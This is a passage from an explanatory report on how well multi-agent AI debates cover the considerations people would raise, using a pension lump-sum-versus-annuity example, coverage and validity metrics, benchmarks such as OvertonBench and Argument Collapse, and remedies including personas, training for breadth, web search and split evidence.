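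Chen proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. In the largest test, 67 models from 21 providers answered 330 open-ended mathematics problems, and a program checked their final answers. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all pairs of models. It predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

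Chen's explanation is that a few problems defeat every model at once. Suppose this happens on a share π of problems, and that on the rest each model fails independently with probability α₀. All m models then fail at the rate

π + (1 − π) · α₀ᵐ.

Adding models shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change π. With π at 5% and α₀ at 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of problems, five all fail on just over 5%, and fifty still all fail on 5%. Correlations between pairs of models can't separate the two kinds of failure.

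Open-ended questions produced more of these universal failures than multiple-choice ones. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options, at least one model got each question right, but all the models failed the same 10 questions once the options were removed. With many models and four options, one model may well guess correctly. A pension advocate has no list of options that includes "surviving spouse", so multiple-choice tests may understate how often a group of advocates all miss the same point.

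The 5.2% figure is based on 17 problems and has a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, though even the lower end is above the prediction. The discrepancy was zero with two models, small in small groups, and larger in bigger ones, so pairwise correlations should be a tolerable guide for a panel of three. Chen also counted wrong answers from models working alone, whereas in a debate, what one advocate says can remind the other of something that neither would have raised unprompted. Still, anyone who adds a third advocate or a panel of critics should count the considerations that all of them miss instead of estimating the number from pairs.

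### Measuring a debate

Measuring the miss rates used in the formulas requires a reference list. People who haven't seen the debate should supply it, because someone who has just read three rounds on growth and longevity will tend to think in those terms. For the pension question, they might include a pension counsellor, several retirees who faced the same choice, and a widow whose husband chose a plain annuity. Each should write separately before any discussion, working from a description of the couple's situation. If they see only "lump sum or annuity?", they may accept the advocates' framing and leave out the same options.

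The number of people matters too. If one person in ten would think of a consideration, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten people will raise it, and an 88% chance with twenty. The list can also draw on existing material, such as the human-written debate essays that *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares with AI-written ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how AI systems represent human disagreement, recommends recording who proposed each viewpoint and who judged it relevant, and deliberately looking for perspectives that models seldom produce. Raters can't reveal what is missing from the list they are given, however diverse they are.

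Next, the user or a counsellor who knows the user's circumstances weights the items by their importance to the user, before anyone scores the debate. How often people mention a point is a poor guide to its importance, since a rarely mentioned point may decide the matter for a retiree whose spouse has no income.

The next step is to match the debate against the list, which someone does by splitting the debate into single arguments, merging paraphrases, and going through the list item by item. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan give each item one of three verdicts: the text asserts the point, mentions it only to dismiss it, or doesn't mention it. They count the first two as raising the point. This is the better measure for a debate, because a user who reads a rebuttal of the spouse argument still learns that the argument exists.

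Checking item by item takes longer than asking a model for one overall score, but it is more reliable. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), which scores AI-written lists of a paper's weaknesses, warns that comparing whole texts can miss subtle matches and give inconsistent results. Matching items by similar wording can also produce errors. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) found in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* that reference items often repeat words from the question, which makes unrelated arguments look alike, so several arguments can match the same item. Their program masks the question's common words and pairs an argument with an item only if each is the other's best match. With such strict pairing, a sentence that raises two considerations should count as two arguments, as in "The payments stop when you die, so your wife and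 your children get nothing."

Two ratios summarize the result. If H is the set of considerations on the human list and D is the set that the debate raises, Wu and Bodhwani's definitions amount to

coverage = |D ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |D ∩ H| / |D|,

where |D ∩ H| is the number of considerations in both sets. *Validity* is the share of the arguments raised that people recognize as relevant. Taken literally, the formula penalizes a good argument that the list's writers overlooked, so people should also review the arguments that match nothing and decide which are relevant. For weighted coverage, add up the weights of the items that the debate raises and divide by the total weight of the list.

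The last step is to ask the same model once for the pros and cons of each option, allowing it as many words as the whole debate, and compare the results. If the single answer covers just as much, the debate hasn't improved coverage. It might still be worthwhile for another reason, such as the protection Carro and colleagues observed against abandoning correct answers.

The table works through the pension debate with invented results. The weights run from 1 to 3 and add up to 20.

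| Consideration | Weight | Lump-sum advocate | Annuity advocate | Debate as a whole | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the money | 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Investment growth | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Market falls | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Living longer than expected | 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Inflation | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fees | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
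| Temptation to spend | 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Surviving spouse's income | 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| User's health | 3 | no | no | no | no |
| Mixing the two options | 2 | no | no | no | no |
| **Coverage** | | 30% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| **Weighted coverage** | | 25% | 55% | 60% | 65% |

The debate raises more considerations than the plain request, but it misses the spouse, so it scores lower when considerations are weighted by importance. Suppose seven of the debate's 12 distinct arguments match the list, which makes its validity 58%. If people judge three of the other five relevant, validity rises to 83%. Those three still shouldn't be added to the list used to compare the two systems, because additions that come only from the debate would favor it.

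The table also shows a problem with using r to judge a debate. The lump-sum advocate misses 70% of the list and the annuity advocate misses 40%, so if their misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 28%. The actual rate is 30%, which gives a correlation of only 0.09, even though the two advocates share three blind spots, including two of the three most important items. The correlation is low because each advocate skips points that help its opponent, which offsets the effect of the points that neither can think of. With more one-sided points, r could be negative. The joint miss rate is therefore the right measure for judging a debate. A researcher can test whether two models have the same blind spots by having both argue the same side, or asking both a neutral question, and calculating r from those answers.

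One debate on one question is also too little evidence to judge a system. A consideration that each copy misses 90% of the time will appear in about one debate in five, so a single run can make a system look better or worse than it is. Several runs on each of several questions give a steadier average.

### Human references in existing benchmarks

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the largest human reference of this kind in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of views that people regard as reasonable. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each person three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on at least ten statements by others, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used a program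 to group participants who voted alike, and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4.

On gun control, for example, the votes revealed six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. But if about 61% of participants held one of those viewpoints and 5% held the other, as they did here, the answer would score 0.66 when weighted by popularity. Across all questions, the models averaged 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the unweighted score to 0.69, which still left out almost a third of the viewpoints.

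These scores measure whether people felt represented, which isn't quite the same as whether an answer mentioned their reasons. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, since people who share a view can disagree about whether an answer represents it. Small groups are a problem for unweighted coverage because it gives every viewpoint the same influence. In a carbon-emissions example on the poster for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, the three viewpoints have 49, 3 and 8 supporters, so the view of three people counts as much as the view of 49.

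*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its arguments from about 1,200 Reddit threads in forums about economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method, PluralEval, splits comments into single opinions, groups similar ones, and has a model check which groups an answer expresses. These groups are closer to a list of considerations than OvertonBench's viewpoints are, and the method needs no new survey. Answers covered fewer of the opinions when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Someone testing a pension debate should therefore include questions such as "I'm leaning toward the annuity. Is that right?", since real users write that way.

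Two points from the paper's reviewers also apply to a debate. One reviewer noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. Another objected to counting every viewpoint a model produced across several samples, because a user sees only one answer. For the same reason, a debate's coverage should be the average over runs, not their combined total. Reddit comments also need cleaning. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), another benchmark that uses them, reports substantial noise and loosely related material.

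A low score may partly reflect a harsh standard, since a list pooled from many people contains more points than any one of them would raise. *Beyond Rating* (2026), which evaluates AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers, says it is often impractical to expect one review to include every human reviewer's criticisms. It instead compares each AI review with the single human review it matches best. Scores for AI peer reviews can be high. In *PRAIB* (2026), they recovered on average 89% of the strengths that human reviewers named and 79% of the weaknesses, though the models often listed more points than people did.

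Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, deal with the harsh standard by measuring people the same way. They randomly split human responses into two equal groups, using one as the reference and the other to show how much of that reference a fresh sample of people would cover. A program converts each text into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and a human response counts as covered if a model's output lands near enough to it.

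Five open models did three creative tasks: listing uses for a rope, listing unrelated words, and writing short Harry Potter fan fiction. The second group of people covered about 89% of the reference in every task, while the models averaged 35%, 39% and 47%. Depending on the task, 94% to 98% of what the models wrote was within the human range, so their validity was high even though their coverage was low. They fell furthest behind on unusual responses, the ones least like other people's. Pooling the outputs of several models increased coverage, but each added model helped less, and the pool never matched the human group.

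The models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and thinking up uses for a rope is quite different from advising on a pension. Closeness in the space is also an imperfect test of similar meaning. Two people and two AI judges checked pairs that the program treated as matches, and found 77% of the rope-use pairs clearly similar, but only 32% of the fan-fiction pairs clearly similar in their events. The comparison group is still worth copying. If eight retirees cover 75% of the considerations that eight others list, then a debate that covers 70% of them does about as well as a group of people would.

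Any coverage figure also depends on how finely the list divides its items, so figures are comparable only if they come from the same list. Yang and colleagues' models covered about 40% to 53% as much as people did under the main definition of "near enough", 21% to 36% under a stricter one, and 60% to 70% under a looser one. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) found a similar effect in book reviews. Gemini 2.5, instructed to write as various kinds of reader, touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers discussed, but coverage of whole perspectives, meaning combinations of topics within a review, was considerably lower for all models. In the pension debate, a remark about inheritance is enough to cover an item called "family", but an item called "what the surviving spouse will live on" is much harder to cover.

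### How the measurement can fail

The most damaging mistake is to let a model write the reference list, because the list then has the same gaps as the debate. In the 20-consideration example, two copies together raise about 76% of the true list. If a third copy writes the reference list, it will usually include the 14 familiar considerations and leave out most of the six hard ones. Measured against that list, the same debate scores about 96%.

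Having people review a machine-written list only partly solves this. Fu and colleagues started from a collection for which a machine generated 218,000 perspectives on social situations and people then reviewed them. A reviewer can easily strike out a bad item, but to notice a missing one, they have to think of it themselves, which the model failed to do. Lists supposedly written by people can have the same problem. *PRAIB* acknowledges that some of its human reviews may contain AI-written text. For a pension list, it could help to ask contributors not to use a chatbot, or to interview them.

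Automated matching also introduces errors. In a check of 100 pairs, Mundada and colleagues' matching model agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Most disagreements arose because the model accepted opinions on the same topic that made a subtly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models, because it applies to all of them. That is reasonable if it applies equally to each, but it still inflates absolute coverage. If a debate really covers 60% of a list and the matcher wrongly credits a quarter of the missing items, the measured figure is 70%. Shared blind spots are especially likely to be wrongly credited, since the debate often touches on a neighboring topic. For example, a lenient matcher might count "an annuity ends when you die" as raising the question of the spouse's income.

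Automated ratings can also look more reliable than they are. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate answers to 15 political questions, based on their written views and their ratings of other answers. The predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings. The resulting model scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but the researchers had replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first instead of seventh. Some reshuffling is unsurprising because the scores were close together. This method may be good enough to place one new system among others that people have rated, but it can't replace human raters.

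Using a matcher from the advocates' own model family adds another risk, self-preference bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges favored answers from their model family about as much as their own, although the family figure includes the judge's own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) documents the bias even in judges that score against explicit checklists, and it grew with answer length on two of the benchmarks. The bias may be smaller in matching, because deciding whether a debate mentions the spouse depends less on taste than ranking medical answers does. A matcher from a third provider is still an inexpensive precaution. People should also check a sample of its verdicts,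 particularly the items it marks as raised. Wu and Bodhwani add that such checks matter most for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

Finally, coverage rewards quantity. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that OvertonBench's score always improves when an answer includes more perspectives, even though longer answers may be harder to read. An advocate that recited 40 one-line points would have excellent coverage but might leave the user no better informed. Measuring validity catches irrelevant points, and merging paraphrases catches repetition, but neither catches a long list of true but trivial remarks. A fixed word limit and importance weights help limit such lists. Another check is to ask users, after they have read the debate, which considerations they would now take into account, because a single mention of the spouse in round three counts as coverage even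 if no reader remembers it.

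## What can be gained while keeping one model

A developer whose debates have a high joint miss rate can try several adjustments before paying for a second model. The table shows what each one changes and which kinds of blind spot it could plausibly address.

| Remedy | What it changes | Gaps it could close |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | How often the model picks unlikely words | Recall |
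| Personas | The associations that the instructions trigger | Recall, sometimes framing |
| Instruction to be novel | Whether an advocate may repeat earlier points | Recall |
| Listing before arguing | How many points the model considers before taking a side | Recall, some framing |
| Training for breadth | The weights | Recall, possibly policy |
| Web search | The facts and cues in front of the model | Knowledge, recall |
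| Separate evidence | How much of their reading the advocates share | Knowledge, recall |

### Temperature and personas

Temperature is a setting that controls the randomness of a model's word choice. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results:

p_T(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/T).

A temperature above 1 narrows the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. If temperature applied to whole considerations, setting it to 2 would undo the earlier example of preference training, bringing the odds favoring investment growth over the spouse from 100 to 1 back to 10 to 1. But it applies to every token, so a high temperature also produces odd words and broken sentences, and developers rarely go far above 1.

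Temperature seems to matter little within the usual range. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one model forecast events together at temperatures from 0 to 1, and found no significant difference in accuracy. At 0, which removes random sampling, the copies still had 72% of their usual initial disagreement because each had read some different documents.

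Personas more directly affect which points a model raises, but *LLM Tropes* found many of the same reasons under opposite political personas. A persona works best when it is closely tied to the missing point. An advocate told to argue as a widow whose husband chose a plain annuity would almost certainly mention survivor benefits. But whoever writes that instruction must already suspect that the spouse matters, and could tell both advocates that. A varied set of generic personas avoids this problem and may be enough for common topics, as Gemini 2.5's book reviews suggest.

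### Telling advocates to say something new

A developer can also require something new in every turn. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) tested this on 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship, each debated in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. In every debate, each side had four short turns, consisting of an opening, a rebuttal, a cross-examination and a closing. Four models from different providers shared the speaking roles, so copies of a single model might respond differently.

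Lai ran all 426 debates with ordinary instructions and again with an added rule. Each turn had to introduce at least one argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on some group, or tradeoff that hadn't appeared before. Another model then split each turn into one to four claims, and a program compared each claim c with the earlier claims in the same debate:

repetition of c = highest similarity between c and any earlier claim,

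where 1 means practically identical. Averaging over claims shows how much a debate returns to old ground.

The rule lowered this average in every language, but only by 0.002 to 0.027, depending on the language and on which of three programs measured similarity. Lai tried a stronger version on ten motions in English and Chinese, instructing each speaker to review the whole debate silently, identify every point already made, and restate none of them, even in different words. With the main program, similarity fell by 0.029 in English and 0.027 in Chinese. Both drops were smaller than the gap between the two languages in the main experiment, where Chinese debates scored 0.047 higher than English ones. Translating the Chinese debates into English removed most of that gap, so it came largely from the language of the text.

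Small changes in the average may still matter. An AI judge rated English debates as more engaging and their final arguments as better under the milder rule, although the gains in Chinese weren't significant. The similarity score is also a crude measure, since it correlated only weakly (0.195) with people's judgments of whether one claim repeated another.

The bigger problem is that an advocate can obey the rule without raising a new consideration. If it has already used the 2008 crash to argue that markets fall, it can make the same point with the crash of 2000. The rule discourages repetition, but it doesn't help the advocate find what matters to this user.

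### Listing considerations before arguing

Before assigning sides, the developer can ask one copy of the model to list considerations about the couple's situation, including other options and effects on other people, and give the list to both advocates. The list can then include a mix of lump sum and annuity, which neither advocate would gain by raising. Asking separately about each affected person and each stage of retirement should also work better than asking once for 40 points, because each question gives the model a new cue.

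The measured gains are modest. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions about social situations and compared its answers with a list of reference perspectives. Another program estimated the probability that an answer expressed a reference perspective, and the score is the average of these probabilities as a percentage. Telling the model to present several perspectives raised the score from 21.0 to 27.3. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found that frontier models, which are larger, also often default to a few standard answers when many are valid.

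A list also helps only if its contents reach the user, so the software should show any listed points that neither advocate picked up.

### Training for breadth

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained the model itself, first to imitate about 16,000 sample answers that each presented several perspectives and then a summary. Next, the model wrote several answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the above-average answers more likely. The program gave each answer up to 1.5 points for covering the reference perspectives, 0.3 for keeping its own perspectives distinct, and 0.2 for correct formatting.

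The table also gives results on an adapted version of OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with a Gemini model as the judge.

| Model and method | Fu and colleagues' test | Adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain request | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for breadth | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

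Training worked much better than prompting the same model, and the trained model no longer needed to be told to give several perspectives. But the improvement over prompting was 73% on Fu and colleagues' own test and only 27% on the outside benchmark, where GPT-5.4, without special training, did about as well as the trained model. A developer who already uses a strong model might therefore gain less.

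Without the reward for distinct perspectives, a smaller model in the same study kept writing longer answers, which raised its coverage score through padding. But giving distinctness as much weight as coverage lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference perspectives.

Training could even address a policy gap if the reward favored tactfully mentioning the user's health. It can't reliably teach a model to raise points missing from the reference list, because those points earn no reward for coverage, and Fu and colleagues' list was originally machine-written. The researchers also trained their models to give balanced answers, so a model that argues one side would need a different reward.

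### Web search

Search can supply facts that the model didn't learn in training. For example, an advocate could find last month's change to the user's pension scheme if the scheme has published it and the advocate searches for the scheme by name.

It may also widen the range of claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 models with an ordinary Google search on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. The models answered 200 differently worded requests on each topic. Other models split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i, the diversity of a sample is

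D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

D is the number of equally common claims that would give the same diversity. Four equally common claims give D = 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the sample and the others 1% each, D is only about 1.2. The researchers also trimmed the samples to make them comparably complete, since a larger sample turns up more rare claims.

Search results had an average diversity score of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most diverse model. The researchers searched only for the name of the topic and took up to 40 pages, while they prompted the models with 200 wordings at a temperature of 1. This is further evidence that rewording and random sampling add only limited diversity.

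Wright and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which the software adds passages from web pages to the model's instructions. Their statistical estimates are about 940 for a typical model without retrieval, 1,600 with it, and 3,110 for search itself, so retrieval closed about 30% of the gap between the model and search. Retrieval helped more where the source pages were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics (12 countries and a general group).

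Switching to a larger model in the same family might not help, because larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. But newer generations were more diverse in most families, and the study's newest models date from 2025, so current ones may have narrowed the gap. The measure counts every distinct claim, whether or not it is true or useful, and pools far more text than a user would read, so it can't show how many extra considerations a three-round debate would gain.

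Search can also make copies differ, because each copy writes its own queries. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes five runs of one agent on the question of whether the website WorldAtlas would make a certain change by a deadline. Every run started at a 50% probability, but different searches found different evidence, and the estimates spread out to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Two pension advocates may diverge less if both search for "lump sum or annuity", a query that also carries the user's framing into the results.

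### Giving each advocate different evidence

A developer can give the advocates different material to read. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) recommends this after finding that models with the same context rarely changed their answers. Forcing them to disagree raised the rate only from 6.4% to 7.7% of cases.

Li and colleagues tested how giving copies of a model different evidence affects their forecasts. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini estimated the probability of "yes" for 250 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using up to 20 documents per question. In the ordinary version, every copy read all the documents. In the split version, all three read the most relevant half, and a program distributed the rest so that each copy had some documents to itself. The copies then exchanged reasons, and any document that one copy cited became available to the others before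 they forecast again.

When the copies had the same evidence, a single exchange removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. When the evidence was split between them, they converged much less and their errors were less correlated. For example, one question asked whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. Two copies had read about the August summit and estimated 97%. The third had documents that described the summit as over, with no new meeting scheduled, and estimated 3%. After the exchange, the two confident copies dropped to 7% and 8%, and no new meeting took place.

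The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. FutureX is a second set of 231 questions.

| Version | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, copies share forecasts and reasons | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same evidence, copies share only reasons | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
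| Split evidence, copies share only reasons | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

Hiding the numerical forecasts produced nearly all of the gain on Polymarket, while splitting the evidence helped on FutureX. When the researchers applied the same correction for overconfidence to every method, the split version's remaining lead over ordinary debate wasn't significant on either set. Schneider and Schramm (*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, 2025) gave three copies of one model separate information on 202 questions and found no benefit from deliberation. But that information didn't improve forecasts even before deliberation, so pooling it was unlikely to help.

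A simple model shows why splitting evidence has limited power. Suppose each document introduces its own error, and a copy's overall error is the average over what it reads. Let π be the share of a copy's reading that the other copy also has, and let e be the correlation between their errors on the documents they don't share. Li and colleagues' equations then give

error correlation = π + (1 − π) · e.

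If two pension advocates share ten documents and each has five more of its own, π is 0.67. If their errors on the separate documents are independent, the overall correlation is also 0.67. If their identical weights lead them to misread the separate documents in similar ways, so that e is 0.5, the overall correlation rises to 0.83.

Two of the study's failures match gaps in the pension debate. All three copies thought the American football player Jaelan Phillips was unlikely to be traded because no document mentioned trade talks, but he was traded. That was a knowledge gap, and dividing the documents differently couldn't have closed it. Another question asked whether Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" on an earnings call. Every copy found documents with the phrase "Comparable Store Sales", overlooked the difference, and kept its estimate above 90%, but the answer was no. This error resembles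 a framing gap because it came from how all the copies read the question.

Giving participants separate evidence also carries a risk, because a fact that only one of them has may never come out. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites HiddenBench, a test in which groups of models had to combine scattered facts to reach the right decision. Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. Those groups were cooperating, whereas an advocate may omit facts that hurt its case. For example, if only the annuity advocate receives the page on survivor benefits, it may not mention how a plain annuity would affect the spouse. It is safer to give both advocates the scheme's own rules, divide only the background reading, and share all of it with both after the first round.

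### How failures show in a transcript

The most common problem is probably that the model repeats an earlier reason in new words. In one of Lai's English debates, one claim was that art can be "assessed objectively" and a later one was that it can be "evaluated objectively." The repetition is harder to spot in the pension example, where "nobody knows how long they will live" becomes "you could be 95 with nothing left." Rewriting each argument as "choose this option because…" makes it easy to see. Some overlap is healthy, since an advocate has to return to a point to rebut it.

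Pressure to be original can also lead an advocate to invent a consideration, such as a tax exemption that doesn't exist. A precise, convenient fact without a source is a warning sign, especially if the opponent disputes its importance but not its truth, because the opponent has the same weights and may find the invention just as plausible. In their instructions, Li and colleagues required a document reference for every claim and warned that others would ignore arguments without one. References make claims easier to check, but someone still has to read the documents. The Starbucks forecasts, for example, cited real documents that didn't support them.

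If both advocates have read the same top search results, they cite the same pages or, where the transcript shows no citations, use the same statistics and examples. In later rounds, they then dispute how much each fact matters. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) distinguishes *evidence expansion*, where a later round adds new evidence or a new independent inference, from *recalibration*, where the agents only weigh the old evidence differently. A reader can label every turn after the openings this way, and a debate with no expansion has gained little from its extra rounds. The search logs are a more direct check. If each advocate opened five pages and four were the same, the whole debate draws on only six pages. The developer can then block one advocate from pages the other has opened, though results further down the list may be less reliable.

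## Whether models from different providers raise different arguments

If copies of one model keep leaving out the surviving spouse, the developer can replace one of them with a model from another provider. The new model has different weights, so it may leave out different things. But providers probably train on much of the same public text, and they post-train for similar purposes, so the new model may also start with growth, inflation and longevity.

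### Main arguments from five providers

*Argument Collapse* is the most direct test, because it compares people with models from five providers on the same questions. The human writing includes 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a former New York Times feature in which invited writers answered a contested question. It also includes 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. The researchers left out questions whose answers change quickly. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote 23,381 essays on the remaining questions, without web search.

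Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and supporting reasons and compared them in pairs. Two arguments counted as a match if they were equivalent or overlapped strongly. On 100 test pairs, Gemini's labels agreed with those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

The main measure is the *unique rate*, the share of arguments that match no other argument in the same group. A larger group offers more chances of a match, so the researchers calculate the rate for samples of equal size m. If argument i matches dᵢ others in group G, then

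U_m(G) = (1/|G|) · Σᵢ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1),

where |G| is the number of arguments in the group and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each fraction is the chance that m − 1 randomly chosen companions include no match for argument i. Suppose six people answer a question, two of them make the same argument, and the sample size is five. The other four arguments are always unique. Each of the matching two is unique only if the sample leaves out its twin, which happens one time in five. The unique rate is therefore (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.2)/6, or 73%.

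In the first test, each model answered the questions several times without being asked for variety, and the researchers picked one representative main argument per model. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease but no longer trying for total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument.

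The comparison favors people in two ways. Editors invited the writers and presumably wanted a range of views, and using one representative answer per model hides the model's less typical answers. Still, a gap this large suggests that a model from a second provider, given ordinary instructions, will seldom add a new central argument to a debate.

### What the models found when asked for variety

In the second test, the researchers asked each model to write as many essays per question as there were human writers, and to vary the positions, reasons and structure as much as possible. Unique rates rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But a model can vary its essays without raising the points that people raise, since 40% to 52% of the main arguments in these essays on the New York Times debates, depending on the model, matched none of the human writers' arguments.

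Coverage of the human arguments, meaning the share of distinct ones that a model also produced, is a better guide to missing considerations. Individual models covered between 50% (Claude) and 55% (Gemini). All five together covered 73.9%, or 63.1% in the Boston Review forums. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one writer had made. These figures imply that about four in five of the distinct arguments were each made by only one writer.

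Some of the missing arguments are ordinary. In a debate on whether overcrowded national parks should restrict access, one writer wanted to raise entrance fees, and none of the five models made that its main argument in any essay. The researchers counted only main arguments here, so a model may have mentioned fees in passing. In a two-sided debate, a passing mention would count as raising the point, so the models could cover more considerations than these figures suggest.

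The figures also don't show that a few more writers would have done better. In samples of up to five human essays per debate, 65.3% of the arguments matched none of the others. So the other writers, up to four of them, made the same argument as a given writer only about a third of the time, while one model asked for variety matched about half of the distinct arguments. The comparison is rough, because nobody had asked the writers to cover the whole subject and the editors had probably chosen them to differ. But it suggests that a single model's range isn't especially narrow by human standards. The problem is that different models miss many of the same arguments.

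Some of the older debates may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the comparison on six Boston Review forums published between May 2025 and February 2026. All six appeared after Gemini's training cutoff, but only one appeared after GPT's and one after Claude's, and the other two providers don't disclose their cutoffs. With the plain prompt, 35.6% of the models' main arguments were unique, compared with 84.0% of people's. With the diversity prompt, the models recovered 53.8% of the human arguments. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain the convergence, but the evidence is limited because there were only six forums and most of them predate some of the models' cutoffs.

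### From five models to two

Most developers will use two providers rather than all five. The study reports coverage for single models and for the whole pool. It also reports that, on average, 2.45 of the five models found any given human argument, which limits the coverage a pair could achieve.

If k of the five models find an argument, the chance that a randomly chosen pair of models both miss it is

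C(5 − k, 2) / C(5, 2),

which is 100% when k is 0, 60% when k is 1, 30% when k is 2, 10% when k is 3, and zero above that. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models found the argument for better education about hand washing, so any pair would include at least one of them. Only one model found the argument that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, so a random pair would miss it 60% of the time.

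All five models missed 26.1% of the human arguments. Across all the human arguments, an average of 2.45 models found each one, so the average for the remaining arguments must be about 3.3. Pairs of models would cover the most arguments if three or four models found each of the remaining ones, and the fewest if either one model or all five found each. The range in the table runs between these two extremes.

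| Models, all asked for variety | Distinct human arguments covered |
|---|---|
| One, on average | 49% |
| Two, on average (calculated) | 55–69% |
| Five | 73.9% |
| Two with independent gaps (calculated) | 74% |

(The 49% is 2.45 divided by five. It is slightly below the range for single models, probably because it averages over arguments instead of debates.)

A second provider therefore adds between 6 and 20 percentage points on average, and five models cover about as much as two models with independent errors would. If all the models miss equal shares, the 6-to-20-point range corresponds to an error correlation between about 0.2 and 0.75.

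Even this gain may come partly from writing more essays, not only from changing provider. A pair of models wrote twice as many essays as a single model, which might have found some of the extra arguments if it had written that many. The result also depends on asking for variety, which ordinary debate instructions don't do.

A debate also differs from the study in that each provider's model argues only one position, while every model in the study could argue for any position. Suppose only the second provider's model readily mentions the surviving spouse. If that model is defending the plain annuity, mentioning the spouse would not help its case, and the model arguing for the lump sum still omits the spouse. The developer can run the debate again with the models swapped, or ask both models for considerations before assigning sides.

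### Supporting reasons

The spouse would more likely appear as a supporting reason than as a central claim. To compare supporting reasons, the researchers chose 16 New York Times debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. Of the supporting reasons people gave, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' reasons with the plain prompt and 22.9% with the diversity prompt. People more often cited a specific case or measure, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy or the use of complex passwords, while models more often cited a general principle or unnamed research.

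The researchers also calculated the share of each model's reasons under the plain prompt that none of the other four models gave. The first column of figures counts a reason as new if it neither matches nor strongly overlaps another model's reason. The second counts it as new unless another model's reason is fully equivalent.

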